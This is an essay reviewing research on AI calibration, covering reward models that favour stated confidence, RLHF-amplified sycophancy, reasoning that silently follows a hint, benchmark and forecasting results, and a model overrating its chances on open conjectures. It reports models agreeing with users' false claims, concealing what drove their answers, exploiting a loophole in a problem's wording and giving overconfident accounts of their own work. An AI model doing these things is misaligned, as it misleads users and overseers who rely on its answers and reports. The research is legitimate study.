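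Suppose a fire alarm incurs a loss of 100 for a missed fire and 1 for a false alarm. If the probability of fire is $p$, the expected loss is $1-p$ for ringing and $100p$ for staying silent, so the alarm should ring when $p$ is above 1/101, or about 1%. An alarm that multiplies the odds of fire by 100 and rings when its inflated probability passes 50% makes exactly the same decisions. The table shows what happens when the true probability of fire is 5%. In the last column, the loss for a false alarm is 20, as it might be in a hospital during surgery.

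| Alarm | Its probability of fire | Expected cost, false alarm costs 1 | Expected cost, false alarm costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, adjusts its threshold to the costs | 5% | 0.95 | 5 |
| Inflated, always rings above 50% | 84% | 0.95 | 19 |
| Accurate, always rings above 50% | 5% | 5 | 5 |

The inflated belief beats an accurate one only if the threshold is stuck at 50%, and it leads to worse decisions as soon as the relative harm of misses and false alarms changes. If an alarm both inflated the odds and lowered its threshold to 1%, the harm of a miss would be counted twice, and the alarm would ring at a true probability of 0.01%. When gradient descent trains a whole network at once, it can adjust the threshold as easily as the belief, so a difference in harm alone creates little pressure to distort the belief.

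### Does fitness beat truth?

A theorem by Prakash, Hoffman and colleagues seems to show that selection works against accurate belief much more broadly. *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2020) compares two strategies for using the same sensory evidence. The "truth" strategy picks the most probable state of the world and acts as if it were certain. The "fitness" strategy calculates each option's expected payoff across all possible states, and it does consistently better.

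When the chance of fire is 5%, the truth strategy is to assume there is no fire and stay silent, which has an expected loss of 5. The fitness strategy is to ring the alarm, which has an expected loss of 0.95. This choice depends on the 5% probability, and a wrong probability could lead to the wrong choice. The theorem is therefore an argument against treating the most likely state as certain, and gives no reason to replace accurate probabilities with false ones.

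Hoffman and colleagues also argue that perception has limited capacity, which shouldn't be wasted on differences that don't affect survival. Suppose pools of water come in four equally common levels of salt, and an animal thrives in the middle two. If it can distinguish only low from high salt, comparing two pools doesn't help, and it chooses a good one half the time. If it can distinguish only suitable from unsuitable pools, it succeeds 75% of the time. An animal that could tell all four levels apart would also succeed 75% of the time, and it could still choose well if its needs changed.

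The philosopher Manolo Martínez objected in 2019 that the argument works only for agents that respond to simple cues. An agent that has to combine several kinds of information to find out what is useful must first represent the facts. This objection limits the theorem's relevance to language models, which face varied tasks. The theorem could still apply to a small network trained on one game, where keeping unneeded distinctions takes up capacity.

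### Optimism from learning by reward

An agent that learns from reward can become too optimistic even when optimism isn't rewarded. After every step, Q-learning moves the network's prediction of future reward towards the reward just received plus the highest of its predictions for the next state. In 1993 Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz pointed out that the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high.

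Suppose $n$ actions are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate $\hat Q(a)$ is off by a random amount spread evenly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest one is not:

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_a \hat Q(a)\Bigr] = \varepsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}.$$

With ten actions and errors of up to 1, the excess is 0.82. The network then learns from this inflated figure and passes it back to earlier states. If this happens at every step and the discount factor is 0.9, the excesses add up to about 7.4, even though the true value of the future rewards is zero.

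The training loss here is usually squared error, which is a proper scoring rule. It doesn't prevent the optimism, because it compares each prediction with a target based partly on another of the network's own predictions. A network can match such targets perfectly and still make overly optimistic predictions. A proper scoring rule calibrates a forecaster only to the targets it is scored against, so the loss function alone doesn't ensure calibration to actual outcomes.

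Overestimating the value of actions changes an agent's choices only if it overestimates some actions more than others. When some estimates are noisier than others, the agent will favour the actions it has the least information about. Double Q-learning, which Hado van Hasselt published in 2010, reduces this problem by using one set of estimates to choose the best action and another to estimate its value.

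Sergey Levine described another source of optimism in 2018, in a tutorial on treating decisions as probabilistic inference. In this approach, the agent assumes that it has succeeded and infers what it must have done. An outcome with reward $r$, which is never above zero, counts as a success with probability $e^r$. Suppose the agent can take a sure reward of −3, or a gamble that pays 0 with probability 10% and −5 otherwise. The gamble is worse, because it pays −4.5 on average. But its probability of success is

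$$0.1 \times e^{0} + 0.9 \times e^{-5} \approx 0.106,$$

compared with $e^{-3} \approx 0.050$ for the sure reward. An agent that takes success as given will therefore prefer to gamble. It will also infer that a gambler wins 94% of the time, since $0.1/0.106 \approx 0.94$.

The agent's mistake is to treat something it wants as something it has observed. Bayes' rule is not at fault, because most successful gamblers did win. Levine fixes this by keeping the probabilities of the world's responses at their true values and inferring only the actions. The same mistake can enter through the training data, since a model that imitates only the records of winning gamblers will learn that gambling pays.

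### Raters who reward confidence

Plain rewards for correct answers leave stated confidence out of account. Human raters see it, however, and may pay for it directly. Suppose a rater gives 1 point for a confident answer unless they catch an error in it, in which case they give 0, and gives 0.5 for a hedged answer. If the answer is right with probability $p$ and the rater catches a share $c$ of errors, a confident answer earns on average

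$$1 - c(1-p).$$

If the rater catches 20% of errors, a confident answer scores 0.9 on average when it is equally likely to be right or wrong, and 0.8 when it is certainly wrong. Hedging scores 0.5, so it is never the better choice. The rater would have to catch more than half of all errors for hedging to score higher on any question. A harsher penalty can also make hedging the better choice. If the rater still catches 20% of errors but deducts 4 points for each one caught, a confident answer with probability $p$ of being right scores exactly $p$ on average, and hedging scores higher whenever the answer is more likely wrong than right.

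This reward encourages a network to make confident claims, but not to become more certain internally. Under the harsher penalty, a network with accurate internal probabilities would receive more reward than one whose internal probabilities were as inflated as its claims. Even under the lenient rule, a network would benefit from predicting which of its errors the rater was likely to notice.

Reward models favour stated confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) took nearly 3,000 pairs of better and worse answers from RewardBench, a test for reward models. They added a line to each answer stating high confidence (7 to 10 out of 10) or low confidence (0 to 3), regardless of the answer's quality. They then compared the scores from ArmoRM, a reward model, and from a Tulu 2 chatbot trained with DPO, whose probabilities can serve as rewards.

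| Choice | ArmoRM | Tulu 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Same better answer: prefers high confidence | 97% | 60% |
| Same worse answer: prefers high confidence | 87% | 59% |
| Better or worse answer, no confidence stated: prefers the worse | 8% | 25% |
| Better answer with low confidence or worse with high: prefers the worse | 59% | 36% |

Rewarding confidence in good answers is harmless, but the second row shows that both models also tended to reward it in the worse answers. In ArmoRM this preference was strong enough to reverse most of its judgments of quality. This doesn't show that human raters like high confidence scores as much, since the data used to train reward models seldom include such scores. The models may have extended a milder human preference for confident wording to numerical scores, which they had hardly seen.

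Leng and colleagues tested two corrections. One, called PPO-M, trains the reward model further on identical answers with different confidences, so that it prefers high confidence for better answers and low confidence for worse ones. The other, PPO-C, first scores the answer without its confidence. If this score is $\hat r$, the recent average score is $\bar r$ and the stated confidence is $s$ on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward becomes

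$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)\bigl(s - \tfrac12\bigr).$$

Neither correction requires knowing which answers are true. The table gives averages over six sets of questions, which the models answered both immediately and after reasoning. Calibration here refers to the models' stated confidence.

| Training | ECE, Llama 3 8B | ECE, Mistral 7B | Accuracy, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.387 | 0.369 | 55% |
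| PPO, without asking for confidence | 0.355 | 0.369 | 59% |
| PPO, asking for confidence on some prompts | 0.403 | 0.373 | 59% |
| PPO-M | 0.315 | 0.300 | 60% |
| PPO-C | 0.271 | 0.324 | 60% |

Leng and colleagues' figures for expected calibration error don't support their claim that ordinary PPO damaged calibration. Error rose in 11 of 24 comparisons with the imitation-trained models and fell in 13. Llama's average error fell, probably because its accuracy rose. The third row is better evidence of harm, because the biased reward model scored stated confidence during that training. Llama's calibration error rose to 0.403 with no loss of accuracy, although Mistral's barely changed.

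Both corrections helped, but a lot of miscalibration remained. One reason may be that the PPO-C reward is linear in $s$, so a model gets the most reward by stating full confidence when it expects an above-average score and zero confidence when it doesn't. This teaches a model to separate good answers from bad ones, but not to state 70% confidence when it is right 70% of the time.

### Agreeing with the user

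Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites an experiment in which simple statements such as "I believe the answer is X" led seven families of models to accept wrong answers 63.7% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on approval makes this worse. Suppose a user states a false belief and the starting model agrees with probability $p$. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over its agreeing answers and $m_0$ the average over its correcting ones, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty for leaving the starting model. The ideal result of training changes the probability of agreement by

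$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}.$$

If the starting model agrees with the false belief 20% of the time, every agreeing answer earns 0.2 more reward than every correction, and $\beta$ is 0.1, agreement rises to 65%. Training of this kind changes the probabilities of answers the model could already give, so a model that never agreed would not start to ($p(1-p)$ would be zero).

Shapira and colleagues wrote prompts containing users' mistakes and, for each prompt, generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on 30–40% of the prompts. When the researchers sampled several answers and kept the one with the highest reward, sampling more answers increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others.

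Raters might favour agreement because it feels supportive or because they share the user's misconception. Raters who share the misconception believe the false answer is better, so they would give a model a lower score for correcting the user. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that sycophancy is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, but they have not tested this.

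### Changed answers and changed beliefs

A sycophantic model might know that the user is wrong and agree anyway, or the user's opinion might change what the model believes. Telling these apart requires a measure of the model's belief other than its answer, as it did in Liang and colleagues' shopping-assistant experiments.

Pandey (2026) argues for the first possibility in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*. The study examined twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, focusing on their attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. In every model, many of the heads that responded most strongly to a user's false opinion were also among those that responded most strongly to false statements in general. When Pandey switched off the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B, sycophancy rose from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging facts stayed at about 70%.

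The signal also survived later training. Between Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, which are built on the same base model, sycophancy fell from 39% to 3.5%, but the number of shared heads among the top 72 fell only from 57 to 51. Pandey concludes that these models register the error and that training changes whether they act on it.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, a rival study, weakens this conclusion. It points out that heads chosen by comparing true opinions with false ones probably track truth, and may not carry the opinion at all. The researchers ran Llama 3.1 8B on prompts with and without an opinion, then copied activations from one run into the other, layer by layer, to find where the opinion took effect. The opinion began to influence the final position in the prompt around layer 12, but the model didn't retrieve an answer until layer 17. The opinion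 therefore seems to affect which answer the model retrieves, rather than simply overruling a correct answer it has already retrieved.

The same heads carried the opinion when users described the wrong answer without naming it, for example as "the lightest and most abundant element" instead of hydrogen. But when the user only asked "Are you sure?", a largely different group of heads suppressed the model's original answer, so one explanation may not fit every case of giving in to a user.

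These findings can both be right, because a model may contain an internal signal that the user's statement is false while its search for an answer still goes wrong. Neither study suggests that the model has lost the fact. The tracing study used only questions that the model answered correctly when nobody stated an opinion, so the correct answer was still available. The opinion changed the model's response within one conversation.

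Another way to separate belief from flattery is to tell a model that the user won't see its answer. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) asked two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 factual questions, each accompanied by a user's false claim. They told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would, and always that the score depended only on being correct. The false claim shifted answers by about the same amount whether the models were told the user or only the grader would see them.

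They also attributed false claims to other sources. Claims from experts and reference works moved the models more than the user's did, and a source's influence grew with its stated record of accuracy. *BASIL* (2025) similarly proposes comparing how far a belief shifts a model's log odds when it is attributed to a third party and when it is attributed to the user. Shapira and colleagues found that an unsupported claim had somewhat more influence when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, so the models did give the user some extra deference.

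On this account, sycophancy is largely an overreaction to weak evidence. But the private-grader test can't fully rule out trained deference. A model that learned to agree because raters liked agreement might now do so out of habit, regardless of who is watching.

Instructions that made a model resist users' suggestions also made it resist good sources. Across questions the models had first answered either correctly or incorrectly, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a trustworthy source's suggestion only 27% of the time. The figures for Claude Sonnet 5 were 78% and 98%.

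Shapira and colleagues found that sycophancy and accepting correct answers share a mechanism in two smaller models. Of the models' billions of weights, they set to zero 1,000 of those that most supported sycophancy. The models then gave in to users less often, but also accepted fewer correct answers from reliable sources, while their general abilities barely changed. Training that punishes agreement regardless of the evidence could therefore make a model that gives in too easily resist correct answers instead.

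### Reasoning written to fit an answer

Models that reason before answering might use the reasoning to defend a conclusion they already favour. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) tested three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint. The hint was an expert's opinion, an answer placed in the model's own earlier reply, or a tag marking one option as correct. They called the model's reasoning motivated if it switched to the hinted answer, and used only cases where the written reasoning didn't mention the hint.

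Probes trained on the models' activations before the first word of reasoning could predict whether the reasoning would be motivated, with an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.82. Probes on the activations after the reasoning separated models that had followed the hint from models that would have given the same answer anyway, and did so better than GPT-5 nano, which read the whole text.

In one Qwen model, a probe identified the hinted option with 99% accuracy at the start of the reasoning. Its accuracy fell close to chance (25%) in the middle and rose back to 95% near the end. The model seems to have returned to the hint just before it answered, without mentioning it.

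The early probes don't prove that the models had already decided. Models are easier to sway when they are unsure, so the probes may have partly detected uncertainty. The experiment also didn't vary the training objective, so it can't show that rewards for approval cause rationalization.

A rationalization can affect the model that writes it as well as the reader. When Yaldiz and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning with an argument for the opposite label, the model nearly always adopted that label and gave it a probability close to 1. A model that writes a one-sided case for a hinted answer may likewise become certain of it, even if it was undecided at the start.

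## How far calibration reaches in current models

A highly capable model should stay calibrated on questions unlike any it was scored on in training if accurate belief is a general product of competence, but should become less calibrated on them if calibration has to be rewarded specifically. Several studies from 2026 tested leading commercial models on such questions.

Current models can't clearly settle which view is right, because laboratories don't publish the full objectives used to train them. A laboratory may have rewarded calibrated confidence directly, as researchers have done with small models, without outsiders knowing. Good calibration on a strange question is therefore compatible with both views. Bad calibration in a very capable model is more informative, because it means that competence was not enough. But the tests of language models described here measure stated confidence,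 so a supporter of the first view can reply that the model's internal estimates were better calibrated than the confidence it stated.

### Two hundred private questions

Confidence Bench, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues described in July 2026, has 200 multiple-choice questions divided equally among four categories. The questions are private so that models can't learn the answers in training. A typical spatial question is where a marble ends up after somebody puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over onto a table. In the calculation questions, one slip leads to a plausible wrong answer. The lookup questions require an exact word from a well-known text, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel. The unknowable questions concern facts nobody could work out, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

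Fifteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered every question three times and gave a probability that each answer was right. A human volunteer answered once, with internet access and one minute per question. The table shows the three best models, the volunteer, and the five models with Brier scores worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing blindly and always giving a probability of 25%. The last column shows the Brier score each would have received by giving its overall accuracy as the probability every time.

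| Forecaster | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score if it always stated its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
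| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

A perfectly calibrated model can still score worse than a blind guesser. The guesser is wrong three times out of four, which makes its results fairly easy to predict. A model that is right 67% of the time and always says 67% scores 0.220, which is worse than the guesser's score. By the fairer standard in the last column, only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did badly. Nearly all its confidences were either close to 25% or above 80%, and they had little to do with whether it was right.

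Larger models scored better than smaller ones of the same generation, which fits the view that models become better calibrated as they become more competent. The last two versions of Anthropic's Opus model fit this view less well, because accuracy rose only from 74.5% to 76.0% between versions 4.5 and 4.6, while the expected calibration error (ECE) halved from 0.141 to 0.069. Either a reward for calibrated confidence or a change in how the model reasons could produce this improvement, and the scores aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

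On the unknowable questions, the better models were underconfident. They tended to give 25% as their confidence, although they were right far more often than one time in four. Some of their guesses were presumably educated, since a kiosk is more likely to be some colours than others. Recognising that a question has no findable answer is a real achievement, and it seems to be a general skill. However, the prompt had defined 25 as guessing at random among the four options. The models sorted the questions correctly and then used that number, which is easier than judging how good a guess is.

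### Answers from a folder of documents

Leading models did worse on a more ordinary office task. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave six of them 41 questions about a folder of invented financial and insurance documents. The "clean" version of the folder held only the documents needed for the answer, while the "buried" version added many irrelevant ones. Each model answered each question three times per version and stated a confidence from 0 to 100. The table gives average confidence, then accuracy, for the answers that included a confidence score.

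| Model | Clean | Buried |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol (OpenAI) | 98.5%, 82.9% | 97.7%, 78.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 99.9%, 85.2% | 93.8%, 72.8% |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 (Meta) | 95.6%, 82.9% | 94.5%, 74.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | 92.4%, 87.0% | 85.1%, 74.0% |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 91.8%, 89.4% | 88.2%, 80.5% |
| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu) | 91.5%, 89.4% | 88.9%, 81.1% |

GPT-5.6-sol reported at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers in the clean version, including the 21 the grader marked wrong. Fable 5 was much better calibrated. When the extra documents made the task harder, all six models lowered their confidence, but their accuracy fell further, so they all became more overconfident.

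A preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro had tied for the best Brier score on Confidence Bench, but here the model reported near-certainty on every question. Its calibration may not have carried over between the two kinds of question, as the view that calibration must be rewarded in training would predict. The prompts also differed. The Confidence Bench prompt explained what 25, 50 and 100 mean, and many of the questions there were plainly hopeless, which makes a low number easy to give.

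Part of the measured overconfidence arises because the grading program sometimes rejected a correct answer for its wording, such as a date in another format. When Sánchez accepted a list of such variants, 46 of nearly 1,500 answers changed from wrong to right. That would narrow the gaps but probably not close the largest ones, and many confident errors remained under every grading method Sánchez tried. The test had only 41 questions, so small differences between models mean little.

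### Forecasts of real events

Forecasting is where developers compete most openly on the quality of their systems' probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs ForecastBench, which collects forecasts of events that have not happened yet, so the answers can't be in any model's training data. Half of the 500 questions in each round come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and half come from data series such as share prices. The benchmark uses the same kind of Brier Index (on which always forecasting 50% scores 50) as Murphy's forecasting system, but adjusts it for question difficulty.

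The human standard is a group of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), found that they still led the best AI by 0.017 Brier points and projected parity for November 2026. In July 2026, earlier than projected, FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The p-value for the top system, from Cassi AI, was 0.41, so a gap of that size would be unremarkable between equally good forecasters. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16. These tests did not find a difference, which is weaker than proof that the systems and the superforecasters are equally good.

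Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, disputed the announcement. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts all date from July 2024, when the superforecasters worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts. AI systems have kept improving since then and have answered different questions. The company's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that new AI entries arrive every two weeks, so one could eventually pass the human score by luck. FRI had itself warned that the comparison becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

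Good Judgment's other main objection is that models can copy the market price. Alongside each market question, forecasters see the price from ten days before their forecasts are due. The forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. A model that repeats the price gets well-calibrated probabilities from the market's traders without forming its own.

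In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated how much copying is worth, using results up to 11 August 2026. The table shows scores on market questions only.

| Forecaster | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| FRI's baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the price shown | 70.9 |
| Anyone who copies the price on the day forecasts are due | 72.3 |
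| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

Copying therefore can't explain Cassi AI's score, which was well above what either price would earn. The superforecasters also saw the price, so the comparison was fair in that respect. But Cassi AI is exceptional, since 442 of the 527 entries were significantly less accurate than the market price on the due date. None was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi AI and the superforecasters do beat the price if each is tested alone, which Dominus argues is justified because other people had singled them out beforehand.

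The first two rows are more informative about general-purpose models. Without the price, FRI's baseline models did barely better than forecasting 50% every time. These models lack the research tools of the competition entries, so they may have been calibrated but short of information. When given the price, they did worse by adjusting it than they would have by repeating it.

Newer contests between people and machines avoid the frozen baseline. Metaculus, a forecasting site, gave ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots the same 99 questions in spring 2026 and hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. On a yes-or-no question that resolves yes, the bot team's score is

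$$100 \ln \frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{professionals}}},$$

so a score of −20 means that the bots gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did. The bots averaged −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. They reached −0.26 in the summer round, as Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported in December. Neither of the 2026 gaps is statistically significant. Parity therefore no longer depends on a comparison with 2024, although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

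Both views are consistent with this success. Developers can check forecasting systems against thousands of resolved questions, and the contests use proper scoring rules, so developers aim for accurate probabilities. A harder test is whether the skill extends to other kinds of question. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes a test that FRI ran about a year earlier with conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if a certain party won an election. The AI systems of the time did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts at FRI expected gradual improvement and thought that current systems were still behind the best superforecasters.

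Forecasts of AI progress have also been poor. In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, before the end of the year. AI has since solved one. A single miss like this could be chance, but Alexander notes that forecasters have underestimated AI every year. Because human forecasters made the same mistake, it may reflect a lack of useful precedents more than a fault in how the AI systems learned.

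### One hundred open conjectures

When a model forecasts its own success in mathematics, the error can be in the opposite direction. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, which uses differential equations to study curved shapes. The model was to choose problems it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling in one or two focused sessions, half of them little known and half somewhat known. On 12 August 2026, it gave each one a probability of success between 50% and 99%.

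It then worked on the problems until 1 September, using web search, computation and several copies of itself as researchers and reviewers. A solution could be a proof or a counterexample. The researchers had every solution written in the proof-checking language Lean, and checked that the formal statements matched the original conjectures.

Thirteen problems were excluded. Eight already had solutions when the model gave its forecasts, including two the model had found itself while compiling the list. Another three had no clear true-or-false statement. In the last two, the written question left out a condition and the model exploited the omission, so its answer was correct for the wording but didn't settle what the mathematicians had meant to ask.

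On the remaining 87 problems, the model's average forecast was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions. It solved nine, or 10.3%. Its ECE was 0.513, and its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by forecasting 50% every time. Yet its AUROC was 0.714, meaning that a problem it solved had a higher forecast than one it didn't about 71% of the time.

| Forecast | Problems | Average forecast | Solved | Forecast with odds divided by 14 |
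|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (4.8%) | 7% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5.3%) | 10% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (17.6%) | 16% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (37.5%) | 25% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90% | 0 | 39% |

Khaitan and colleagues found that the model's high forecasts were often for problems whose structure it could exploit. Its typical mistake was to treat a plausible first step as nearly a whole proof. For example, it reduced the problem it had rated at 90% to a set of inequalities that it couldn't prove.

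The model chose the problems itself, which may have exaggerated its overconfidence. If its estimates are noisy, a list of its most promising problems will contain many that it has overrated, just as the highest of several noisy estimates in Q-learning tends to be too high. The request also assumed that 100 suitable problems existed. A model that could find only 30 could complete the list only by rating the other 70 at least 50% likely, and nearly half of the forecasts did fall in the lowest band. The study therefore can't show how the model would rate problems chosen by someone else, or whether its forecasts below 50% are better calibrated.

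The ranking is also uncertain. With nine successes, a rough 95% interval for the AUROC runs from barely above chance to about 0.9. The nine successes are not independent, because one argument settled two linked problems and another settled three.

Even so, selection would have to explain nearly all of the 51-percentage-point gap for the claim that competence brings calibration to hold. A related model, GPT-5.6-sol, was overconfident by about 16 percentage points on the clean document questions. We would expect the error to grow on open problems if models become calibrated only when training rewards it, since unsolved problems have no known answers to train on. But difficulty could produce the same pattern, because a model that nearly always predicts success is most overconfident where it nearly always fails. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*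 (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) also found overconfidence in many models that had to fill gaps in short chains of equations, even though a computer can check such proofs at once.

Good ranking with bad calibration can help a mathematician decide which problem to try first, but not whether to try at all. Suppose that an attempt costs $1,000 and a solution is worth $3,000. By the model's estimates, every problem on the list is worth attempting, because even a 50% chance of a solution is worth $1,500. But the 87 attempts would cost $87,000 and bring in $27,000. The model solved four of the 17 problems that it rated at 75% or higher. Attempting only those would more than double the return on each dollar but still lose money, because the attempts would cost $17,000 and bring in $12,000.

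Dividing the odds of every forecast by 14 could correct most of the error. The last column of the table shows the adjusted forecasts, which imply about ten solutions in total and keep the same ranking. But the 14 comes from the 87 results, so for a new kind of problem, nobody would know what to divide by until the model had attempted many such problems.
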